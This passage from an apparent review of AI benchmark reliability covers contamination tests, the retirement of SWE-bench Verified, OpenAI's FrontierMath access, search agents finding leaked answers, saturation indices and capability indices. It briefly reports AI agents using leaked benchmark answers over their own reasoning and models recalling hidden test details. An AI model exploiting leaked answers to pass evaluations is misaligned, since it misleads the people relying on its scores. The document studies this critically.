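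Completion tests can also greatly overstate how much a leak matters, because a model can recognise a question and still be able to work out the answer. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports signs of memorisation on 72.5% of MMLU questions across six frontier models, but changing the surface form of questions lowered accuracy by only 7.0 points on average.

#### Does the model prefer the published order?

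Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, devised a test with a known rate of false alarms. In most benchmarks the order of the questions is arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the file should have no preference for it. The tester divides the file into consecutive blocks and measures how probable the model finds each block in its published order. The tester then shuffles the questions within the block many times and averages the results. For block i, the statistic is

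sᵢ = log p(published order) − average log p(shuffled orders).

A t-test then checks whether the average of sᵢ across blocks is reliably above zero. At a significance level of 1%, the test will wrongly flag about one clean benchmark in a hundred as contaminated.

To find out what the detection method misses, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on data that included ten test sets. The method detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times and none of the three that appeared once. In further runs, detection became reliable at around four copies. The method also misses reworded questions and needs access to the model's probabilities. The smallest set they included had 500 questions, so it is unclear how well the method would work on the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond.

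The guarantee against false alarms no longer holds if the questions are not in arbitrary order, for instance because similar ones are grouped together. Oren and colleagues suspected this in at least 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files. They tested several open models on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of widespread word-for-word contamination. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) later applied the test to small open models from Google, Meta and Mistral and flagged several multilingual benchmarks for possible contamination.

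A newer method, CoDeC, uses individual questions instead of their order. According to *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a tester measures the model's confidence on a question, then adds other examples to the prompt and measures it again. The examples usually help with an unfamiliar question but can disrupt recall of a memorised one. The contamination score is the share of questions on which confidence falls.

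#### Writing a parallel exam

A parallel exam directly measures how contamination affects scores. The best-known early example is GSM1k, which Zhang, Da and colleagues wrote to match the school mathematics test GSM8K (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). Human writers saw three GSM8K problems and composed new ones that took the same number of steps. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. The team kept 1,205 of the 2,108 drafts, choosing them so that the sizes of the answers also matched those in GSM8K.

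The two sets of problems must be equally hard for this comparison to work, because lower scores on harder new problems would look like contamination. The team therefore asked people to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five. They were right 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Under time pressure, people solved a slightly larger share of the GSM1k problems than of the GSM8K problems. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which predate GSM8K or had little chance to learn it, also did about equally well on both.

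Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k, while the frontier models of 2024 scored about the same on both tests. The frontier models' results fit the formula, since those models already solved nearly every problem, though their developers may also have filtered the training data better. Zhang, Da and colleagues favour the first explanation. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and it would be odd if the company had cleaned the data for that model alone. The affected models could still solve new problems. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 6% lower on GSM1k but still solved more than half of it.

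A parallel exam can fail to detect that a model was trained on imitations of the original questions. If a developer trains a model on thousands of GSM8K-style problems, the model's scores on GSM8K and GSM1k will rise together, leaving no gap between them. Detecting this training requires new questions that test the same ability in a different format, but a lower score on those questions may come from the unfamiliar format.

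#### How easily contamination escapes notice

In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately contaminated small models with benchmark questions and tested whether the contamination could be detected. Training one model on half the questions in six benchmarks, including GPQA, raised its average score by about 9 points more than training without them. Of ten detection methods, the best worked well at first, but all ten became less accurate after further training of a kind developers commonly use, even though most of the extra points remained. When they contaminated models that were already good at reasoning, most methods did little better than chance.

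A negative result from these methods is therefore weak evidence that a reasoning model is uncontaminated. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports that contamination worsened sharply within a month and had reached base models, which have only been through pretraining. Evaluators who keep questions private or write new ones don't have to infer what a model was trained on from its behaviour.

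### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case of contamination involves SWE-bench, a coding benchmark and the predecessor of SWE-Bench Pro. Its tasks come from real bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects. The model can't see the tests that check its code. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, with three reviewing each task, and released the best 500 in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon adopted it as a standard measure of progress in coding.

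In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: faulty tests and leaked solutions. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models' limitations explained the remaining failures.

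OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them, about 16% of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not include. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a code change that had fixed three.

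Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. These tasks account for 6.2 percentage points of the score, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months. One task from the web framework Django required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not clearly specify. GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1, and guessed that the hidden tests would check for it.

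OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about every task: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the task and its official solution, and could change its approach over 15 turns. One AI judge looked for details that a model could give only if it had seen the task before, and another checked that GPT-5 had not revealed them. People reviewed the strongest cases. All three models could reproduce some original solutions or task descriptions. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a task's description and solution when given only the task's identification number.

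These examples prove that some of the material was in the training data, but they do not establish c or r for the whole benchmark. The "edit_only" case could also occur without a copy of SWE-bench in the training data, because Django's release notes are public. A programmer who knows Django well might remember the parameter too. That knowledge is useful in normal work, but it is a problem here because the task is supposed to measure whether a model can work out a fix from a description and the existing code.

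Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but five months later its own audit led to the retraction described earlier. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that scores on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that OpenAI and Anthropic now mention evidence of memorisation in footnotes to their own coding scores.

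Part of this also applies to question-and-answer exams. A leak helps most when a question is impossible to answer as the marker wants. This happens when a coding task requires a function name it doesn't state, or when an exam's answer key is wrong. A model that has memorised HLE's key can earn marks even on questions where the key is wrong.

SWE-bench was unusually exposed to contamination because its solutions were public before the benchmark existed, in code that developers routinely use for training. HLE's contributors wrote new questions, and a wrong answer in its key appears nowhere else unless the contributor took it from a published mistake. MMMU's exposure is closer to SWE-bench's. Contamination is also harder to detect in exams than in code, where a model that reproduces a programmer's exact comment has clearly seen it, because a model that answers "7" may have remembered the number,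 worked it out or guessed.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and also builds models that are evaluated on it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them and has the statements and solutions for all but 50. OpenAI would receive only the statements for those 50, a held-out set that Epoch was still finishing at the time.

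Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 without naming OpenAI, because its contract required permission to name it. Epoch disclosed the partnership around the launch of OpenAI's o3 model and explained only later who owned the problems. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Epoch acknowledged that its contract would have allowed it to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor.

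Access does not prove that OpenAI trained on the problems. Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, in a reply reproduced in the forum thread *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Outsiders cannot check this. A developer could also benefit from the problems without training on them, for example by choosing the model version that scores best on them or by buying practice material in the same areas of mathematics.

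The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, criticised the held-out set because OpenAI would still see the problem statements in advance. This is a serious weakness, though access to the solutions would be worse. A developer with only the statements would have to hire mathematicians to solve problems that take hours or days, which is expensive, but a large company could easily afford it. Problems that OpenAI has never seen would be a stronger check.

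Epoch can still use the held-out set to look for an advantage. If OpenAI's models do worse on those 50 problems than on the other 250, and other companies' models do not, the likely reason is OpenAI's access to the 250. However, the comparison can only detect a large effect. For scores near 50%, the standard error of the difference is √(0.25/50 + 0.25/250), or 7.7 points, so a gap below about 15 points could easily be luck, and the check would probably miss a ten-point gain from access. In the first version of Tier 4, with 20 problems held back and 28 shared, the gap would have to be almost 30 points.

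### Answers found online during the test

Han, Mankikar and colleagues studied three search agents from Perplexity. They recorded every page the agents retrieved and flagged a question if any address contained both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name. By this measure, agents found a copy of the benchmark on about 3.4% of HLE questions and in 2% to 4% of their GPQA attempts. In one case, an agent chose the answer it had found over its own calculation and wrote this in its reasoning.

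On HLE, the agents did better on the flagged questions, by more than 10 points for one agent and 20 for another. Those questions could have been easier, so the researchers blocked Hugging Face and ran them again. Accuracy fell by about 15%, which confirms that the copies on Hugging Face had helped. Only about 3% of the questions were affected, so the copies changed the whole HLE score by about half a point at most. Search itself had a much larger effect, roughly tripling one agent's HLE score, though it hardly changed scores on GPQA.

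Searching Hugging Face addresses for "hle" would also flag a page with "athlete" in its address, and it misses every copy of the benchmark on other sites. The 3% figure does not apply to agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, perhaps because their search tools could not read the site's dataset pages.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguished search results that only pointed to a benchmark, pages that contained the question, and pages that also gave the answer. A language model judged whether a page gave the answer. When people checked its judgments on one benchmark, all of its flags were correct, but it had missed about a sixth of the leaks. The table shows results for Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch agent on six sets of medical and scientific questions, calculated from the published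 counts. The last column assumes that the leaked questions were as hard as the others.

| Benchmark | Questions with a leaked answer | Score on those | Score on the others | Points added by leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 507 of 2,089 | 95% | 85% | 2.5 |
| HLE (subset) | 3 of 149 | 100% | 23% | 1.5 |
| Medbullets | 9 of 298 | 89% | 76% | 0.4 |
| MedXpertQA | 23 of 2,450 | 74% | 40% | 0.3 |
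| MMLU (medical) | 42 of 544 | 98% | 94% | 0.2 |
| MedQA | 34 of 1,273 | 97% | 91% | 0.2 |

Wang, Zhang and colleagues estimate that contamination inflated the agent's HLE score by up to 4%. This matches the difference between its overall score of 24.8% and its score of 20.8% on questions where no search result pointed to a benchmark. But the agent's searches found the answers to only three HLE questions, so copied answers can have added at most two points. Pages that contained a question without its answer did not consistently help.

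Only MedMCQA has enough leaks to estimate r, which is about 0.67. In the training experiment by Wang, Li and colleagues, r was no more than about 0.3. The models and questions differ, but it makes sense that an answer on a page the model is reading helps it more reliably than one it saw during training.

A high leakage rate can still have a small effect on scores. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, yet it scored 99% with search and 97% without. As the formula predicts, leakage could add little because the model already answered almost every question correctly without search. Correcting for leakage also made little difference to Claude Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. After an improved check flagged 11 leaked answers, Anthropic blocked the sources and reran those questions.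 The model still answered eight correctly, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

Searching is also part of research, and an agent that finds the paper behind a question has done something a scientist would do. The result is misleading when the agent finds a page that exists only because of the benchmark, such as a Hugging Face copy of the questions and answers, because a scientist working on a new problem would have no such page to find.

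### How well the defences work

Private questions give the best protection against leakage through pretraining and search, but an evaluator testing a commercial model normally has to send the questions to the company that runs it. Zhang, Da and colleagues expected companies not to train on GSM1k, but held back some extra problems in case they did. Privacy also makes faults harder to find. Outsiders could not check most of FrontierMath, and faults in 42% of its problems went uncorrected until 2026. Ganhotra similarly objects that outsiders cannot inspect companies' internal coding benchmarks, and wants every published score to come with audit results, leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset.

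One way to avoid contamination is to ask about things that did not exist when the model was trained. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) builds questions from facts that changed before or after a model's training data ends and compares the scores on the two sets. This works well for recent facts, but an exam on advanced science mostly covers older knowledge, and the answer to a new question may already have been published. Earlier papers can contain much of the solution even to an unsolved problem. Recent questions may also be harder for reasons unrelated to leakage, and they do not prevent leakage if the model can search the web.

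Blocking websites is easy but always incomplete. After Han, Mankikar and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, copies of the benchmark material remained available in papers, blogs and elsewhere. They also tried limiting search to pages from before the benchmark's release, but some pages have no date for the filter to use. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found such filters inadequate for credible tests of forecasting past events, and recommended a frozen copy of the web from a known date. Wang, Zhang and colleagues similarly propose giving all agents the same closed collection of sources. The collection has to suit the exam, because a source that is safe for one exam can leak answers to another. An agent from the company Valyu appeared to search mainly curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, and had no leaks on MedQA.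 On PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts, its leakage rate was 78%.

Regular renewal limits the damage from all four routes, because a leaked question soon leaves the exam, but it takes more work than any other defence. The GSM1k team wrote almost twice as many school arithmetic problems as it kept. For research-level mathematics, each new problem needs one specialist to write it and another to check it. Each edition also has to be as hard as the last, or a change in difficulty will look like a change in the models. One compromise that takes less work is to renew part of the exam each time and report scores on old and new questions separately. If a model does better on the old questions, that is a possible sign of leakage.

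## Saturation and score patterns across many models

A benchmark with a sound answer key and no leaks still becomes less useful once every strong model answers nearly every question correctly. GPQA Diamond has reached that point, and one model has solved nearly all of the hardest part of FrontierMath.

### Scores in late 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of that model in September 2026, lists scores for six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

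| Model | GPQA Diamond | HLE, with tools | FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 57.2% | 97.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.3% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | – | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% | 65.0% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7% | 63.6% | 73.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% | 63.8% | 87.8% |

Each figure is the model's best score across effort settings, which limit how long it reasons before answering. Choosing the best setting raises the scores slightly, because the differences between settings are partly luck. The Tier 4 percentages fit a set of 41 problems, so GPT-6 Astra missed one. OpenAI gives no score for MMMU-Pro. GPT-5.1, a 2025 model, scored 76.0% on it in the experiments on missing images.

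HLE still has the most room above the leading scores, but less than the table suggests, because faulty answer keys may limit a model that answers every question correctly to about 82%. The models also rank differently on HLE. GPT-6 Astra is first on GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath but last on HLE among the four models with a score there.

The GPQA Diamond scores are too close to rank the models with any confidence. A score of 93% on 198 questions has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so its 95% interval extends about 3.6 points either way and covers every score in that column. Epoch AI runs each model 16 times and averages the results, which reduces the random variation in individual answers but not the variation due to which questions the exam contains.

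That interval overstates the uncertainty when two models answer the same questions, because an unusually easy set raises both scores. The comparison depends on the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5 by 3.4 points, or about seven questions. If Astra got right every question that Fable did and seven more, two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 1.6% of the time. If Astra alone was right on 11 questions and Fable alone on 4, the figure would be about 12%. The published percentages fit both cases, so a reader would need the results for each question to tell them apart.

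Tier 4 has the opposite weakness, because its score gaps are large but rest on few problems. GPT-6 Astra solved 40 and each Claude Fable model solved 36, a lead of almost ten percentage points. Even if Astra solved every problem that a Fable model did, plus four more, there would be a 12.5% chance of all four going to the same model if the two were equally capable. Astra's lead of ten problems over Claude Opus 5 is much harder to attribute to chance.

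Distinguishing between models with similar scores near the top requires a very large exam. A tester would need about 3,300 questions per model to separate a true accuracy of 95% from one of 96% with two independent samples. Fewer would be enough if the models mostly miss the same questions, but GPQA Diamond's 198 questions are few for this purpose.

### Measuring saturation on 60 benchmarks

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied how common this loss of resolution is. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest observable score. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below that level, they call the benchmark stagnated, because a new kind of model might bring back measurable differences. Matching human performance doesn't count as saturation, because models can exceed the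 human score and still differ from each other.

Their saturation index compares the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. For an exam of n questions, they calculate

SE(s) = √(s(1 − s)/√n),

R = (s₁ − s₅)/√(SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²),

index = exp(−R²).

R is the gap between first and fifth place, measured in standard errors. The index is 1 when the gap is zero and falls towards zero as the gap widens. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high from an index of 0.7, where the gap is about 0.6 standard errors, and very high from 0.9.

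Their GPQA Diamond scores range from 87.7% for Grok 4 to 82.9% for GLM 4.6. With 198 questions, that gives R = 0.36 and an index of 0.88. They list Diamond with 564 questions, which would lower the index to 0.80 but leave it in the same band. The five best Diamond scores in OpenAI's table, from 96.0% to 93.7%, give an index of 0.93. Tier 4 has an index of only 0.18, although OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as having saturated it. Both descriptions are reasonable, because Tier 4 still separates Astra from Claude Opus 5 but has only one problem left on which a model could improve on Astra's score.

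The formula divides by √n where the usual standard error divides by n. Akhtar and colleagues chose this because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise almost never count as saturated. With the usual formula, the index for their GPQA Diamond scores falls from 0.88 ("high") to 0.16 ("low"). The order of the benchmarks is more trustworthy than any count of saturated ones, because their own check of 60 benchmarks found that the order hardly changes between the two versions (a rank correlation of 0.92), while only 18.3% of the benchmarks stay in the same band.

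HLE shows the same effect. Its top five scores spanned 11.4 points, which is 1.23 standard errors by the √n formula and 8.7 by the usual one. Its saturation index of 0.22 would be low under either formula, which is consistent with HLE separating strong models. The index treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it doesn't distinguish a saturated benchmark from one on which progress has stalled. LiveBench, a regularly updated set of questions, had an index of 0.99 even though its top models scored only about 79%.

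To choose the benchmarks, the team read 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, which together mentioned 190 benchmarks. It kept text-only benchmarks with clear scoring, current leaderboards and use in at least five reports, then added others from highly cited papers or to fill gaps, such as multilingual tests. The final 60 include GPQA, HLE and FrontierMath, but not MMMU-Pro, because it uses images. Twenty-three researchers recorded each benchmark's properties, and the analysis used 14 properties that might relate to saturation, including age, size, language, answer format and who wrote the questions.

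Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. The share with high or very high saturation was 42.9% among benchmarks released in the previous two years and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. After controlling for age, popularity had little additional association with saturation. Multiple-choice and free-answer benchmarks had similar levels of saturation, and template-based benchmarks did not differ reliably from the others. English-only benchmarks were more often saturated than multilingual ones, but they were also 16 months older on average.

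Larger exams were less saturated, and Akhtar and colleagues count exam size among the strongest predictors of saturation. Part of this effect is arithmetic, because having more questions shrinks the standard error, which lowers the saturation index even when the scores are the same. Writing more questions is still good advice, as the GPQA Diamond calculation shows.

#### Expert authors and hidden questions

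Benchmarks assembled by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. This favours exams such as GPQA and HLE, but the groups differed significantly in age, so some of the advantage may come from crowdsourced tests being older. The study also gave ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples, as an example of a benchmark that had remained unsaturated. But in OpenAI's table, five models now score between 97.5% and 98.5% on its first version and between 89.2% and 95.0% on its second.

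Hiding the test data made no detectable difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If about half of all benchmarks are saturated, there is about a one in 16 chance that none of four private ones would be, even if privacy had no effect. Finding all four unsaturated would therefore have been only weak evidence that privacy helps. The study shows that private benchmarks can still become saturated, but it can't rule out a substantial benefit from privacy.

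Keeping a benchmark's questions private protects scores from leaks, but it doesn't prevent saturation, because a model that really improves will eventually solve hidden questions too. A high score on private questions is still better evidence of ability than the same score on public ones, even if both benchmarks last equally long. Akhtar and colleagues say that saturation is good news when the benchmark is valid and the models have mastered the task. They recommend that developers refresh questions, report uncertainty and decide in advance when to retire a benchmark.

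### Harnesses and self-reported scores

Benchmark scores also depend on how the test is run, which sampling error doesn't account for. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that Epoch AI compared four common software libraries for running benchmarks and found different prompts and temperatures. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is, and one library set it to 0, another to 0.5 and a third to 1. One model's score on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration. That six-point range exceeds the 3.4-point gap between the first and last models in OpenAI's table.

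The company that hosts a model can matter even more. Epoch ran the open model GLM-4.6 on GPQA Diamond through 15 hosting services, and its scores ranged from around 80% to below 40%. The causes included cut-off replies, lower length limits than advertised and settings that never reached the model. On the coding test SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness, the software that gives the model its tools, moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The harness has more chances to help or hinder the model on a long task, so the problem probably grows as benchmarks become longer and more like research.

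Developers have a reason to choose test settings that raise their models' scores. Epoch AI checked whether they do by comparing published GPQA Diamond scores for eight models released between 2023 and 2025 with scores from its own runs.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
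| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare. But the test was lenient, because Epoch's standard errors of two to three points include the luck of which questions are in the exam. Both scores come from the same 198 questions, so most of that luck cancels out when they are compared. Excluding Mistral's figure, which came from an outside evaluator that the company endorsed, six of the seven developer-reported scores were higher than Epoch's, and the seven averaged about one point higher. One point doesn't matter for judging what a model can do, but it is enough to change rankings on a saturated leaderboard. The comparison covers one model per developer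 on one benchmark, so it doesn't include the ten-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Inferring one ability from many scores

Because any single score is this fragile, researchers combine many of them. Psychologists do the same with human tests, using latent factor models to explain correlations between scores in terms of an unobserved ability.

Suppose that, across many models, exams A and B correlate 0.72, A and C correlate 0.63, and B and C correlate 0.56. The simplest factor model assumes that

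score = loading × ability + error,

with scores and ability on a standard scale and unrelated errors on different exams. The loading is the correlation between an exam and the ability. Under these assumptions, the correlation between two exams is the product of their loadings. The square of A's loading is therefore 0.72 × 0.63/0.56 = 0.81, which makes the loading 0.9. B's is 0.8 and C's is 0.7. An analyst can then estimate each model's ability from its three scores, giving A the most weight.

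An analyst cannot test the assumption of a single ability with only three exams, because three correlations are just enough to determine three loadings. Four exams give six correlations but need only four loadings, so a single ability may fit the data poorly, and the analyst can then add a second. Even a good fit does not identify the ability, so whoever reads the results has to decide what to call it.

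Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that in language models the main factor often stands in for size, meaning the number of adjustable values in the network. Suppose that two exams correlate 0.70 with each other and each correlates 0.80 with size. Among models of equal size, the correlation between the exams would be

(0.70 − 0.80²)/(1 − 0.80²) = 0.17.

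Most of the agreement would have come from including both small and large models.

Computer scientists instead used scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's size, training and accuracy, to predict performance from size. Kearns objects that this approach ignores measurement error, so faults in particular benchmarks end up in the estimates of ability. The thesis proposes a structured capabilities model that combines the two methods. In it, a model's size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence its scores, with measurement error allowed for in the scores.

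Kearns fitted all three kinds of model to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open language models. The structured model removed the dominant factor that had tracked size, and fit the data better than the ordinary factor model on measures that penalise complexity. It also predicted scores on held-out benchmarks more accurately than the scaling-law method.

This is an advance on averaging scores, and predicting results on unseen benchmarks is a harder test than fitting existing ones. But that test doesn't show whether the method predicts performance on anything other than benchmarks. The method also requires each model's size, which developers of frontier models rarely publish, so it is hard to use it to determine what the scores in OpenAI's table have in common.

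### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) places frontier models and their predecessors on a single scale. According to Epoch AI, it combines 41 benchmarks, and a model needs results on at least four to be included. An old model and a new one with no benchmarks in common can still be compared through models from the years between that were tested on benchmarks from both periods.

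Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula at the core of the index:

predicted score = 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch originally chose the values that brought predicted scores as close as possible to the observed ones, with a small penalty for extreme values. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

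For an invented benchmark with D = 150 and α = 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 scores 50%, one at 160 scores 88%, one at 170 scores 98% and one at 180 scores 99.8%. Successive ten-point gains in capability therefore raise the score by 38 percentage points, then 10, then less than 2. If the benchmark has 198 questions, sampling error alone makes an estimate of capability uncertain by about 0.7 index points at a score of 50% and about 1.8 at 96%, even though the score itself has a smaller sampling error at 96%.

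*A benchmark is a sensor* explains that 1,000 questions of equal difficulty measure a narrow range of ability well, and that varying their difficulty widens the range but makes the measurement of each part of it noisier. The index avoids this trade-off by using many exams, each informative over its own range.

In the formula, a score of 100% would require infinite capability, so an analyst has to replace it with a slightly lower score. On the invented benchmark, replacing it with 99% gives a capability of 173, while 99.9% gives about 185. Epoch now fits the general index with a Bayesian model, which works with a range of plausible values for each quantity. According to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026), this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates. But the new version is sensitive to the value that replaces 100% (Tim H, 2026, *Epoch's newly Bayesian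 ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*). The formula also allows scores to approach 100% on every benchmark, so the noise ceiling of an exam with many faulty answer keys can be counted as difficulty.

#### What GPT-6 Astra's single number hides

Epoch also calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. For each, it keeps the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability using only the benchmarks in that field. A model with a mathematics index of 170 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as Epoch would expect from a model with a general index of 170.

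Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a general index of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, two points above Claude Fable 5.1 and four above GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's mathematics index is a record 170, but its software index is 164, three points below Fable 5.1's. Someone who chose a programming assistant by the general index would therefore pick the model with the weaker software results. The difference fits an older pattern, described in Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026). Claude models of most generations did better on software than their general index would suggest and worse on mathematics, though the mathematics gap may be narrowing.

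These indices compare models with each other. They can't show whether AI is improving faster in mathematics than in software, because Epoch scales both indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. To get a score in a field's index, a model needs scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that field. GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on Tier 4 is already too high to count towards that minimum.

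The leading models rank in a different order on another composite, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. OpenAI's table lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7, GPT-6 Astra at 61.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.9. Astra scored only 0.3 points above Sol, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its hallucination rate on a test of factual knowledge was 51%, down from its predecessor's 92%. For a researcher who relies on a model's factual claims, this drop might matter more than several points on either index.

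One response is to use more dimensions. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives each model four abilities instead of one, partly because some tasks are trivial for people but hard for models, which makes a single scale of difficulty implausible. Extra dimensions describe the benchmark scores better, but they can't reveal an ability that none of the 41 benchmarks exercises, and choosing a good research question may depend on such an ability.

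### Do correlated exams track research?

Dozens of exams by different authors in different fields agree about which models are better. Neither random error nor one leaked answer key would produce this agreement, so something that many of the exams share is affecting the scores. The agreement alone does not prove that the exams are measuring something real.

The shared factor behind models' benchmark scores could be a broad ability to reason, but it could also be model size, the amount of training, or practice on exam-style questions. Children's shoe sizes and reading scores rise together because both increase with age, and adding hat size would strengthen the pattern without providing any more information about reading. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a similar objection to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), describing the trait the index infers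 as a propensity to score highly on benchmarks. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test and intends it to capture a broad capability, but acknowledges that developers can optimise for certain benchmarks, which would make some models look more capable than they are.

The mathematics of correlation shows what is missing. Let two exams correlate 0.9. Each could still have a correlation of zero with research quality, and a hundred more exams that agreed with both would not change that. Now suppose someone measures research directly and finds that it correlates 0.7 with the first exam. Its correlation with the second must then lie within

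0.9 × 0.7 ± √((1 − 0.9²)(1 − 0.7²)),

or between 0.32 and 0.94. Agreement among exams becomes useful once at least one of them has a measured link to research, because it carries part of that link over to the others. Without such a link there is nothing to carry.

When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of the METR Time Horizon, which estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. This comparison with longer tasks is better evidence than another set of short questions, but the tasks are scored automatically and are mostly in software.

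Correlations across all models can also mislead someone choosing among the best few. Benchmark scores agree strongly in a sample that runs from small old models to frontier ones, because the strong models beat the weak ones on nearly every exam. Among the four models in OpenAI's table with scores on both GPQA Diamond and HLE, the correlation is about −0.9. Four models are far too few to establish a negative relationship, but they illustrate how little the overall pattern helps in comparing the top models. Two models that roughly tie on Epoch's index differed clearly on Epoch's own work, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that neither met the standard for employees.

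### Hardt on rankings and absolute scores

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, offers a reason to keep using benchmarks despite these problems. The Quanta Magazine interview *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) says he regards benchmarks as fundamentally broken but fixable, and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) lists familiar complaints: competition encourages gaming, researchers overfit to fixed tests, results often fail to carry over to the real world, and comparisons between people and machines are especially likely to mislead. These complaints leave open why the field progressed anyway.

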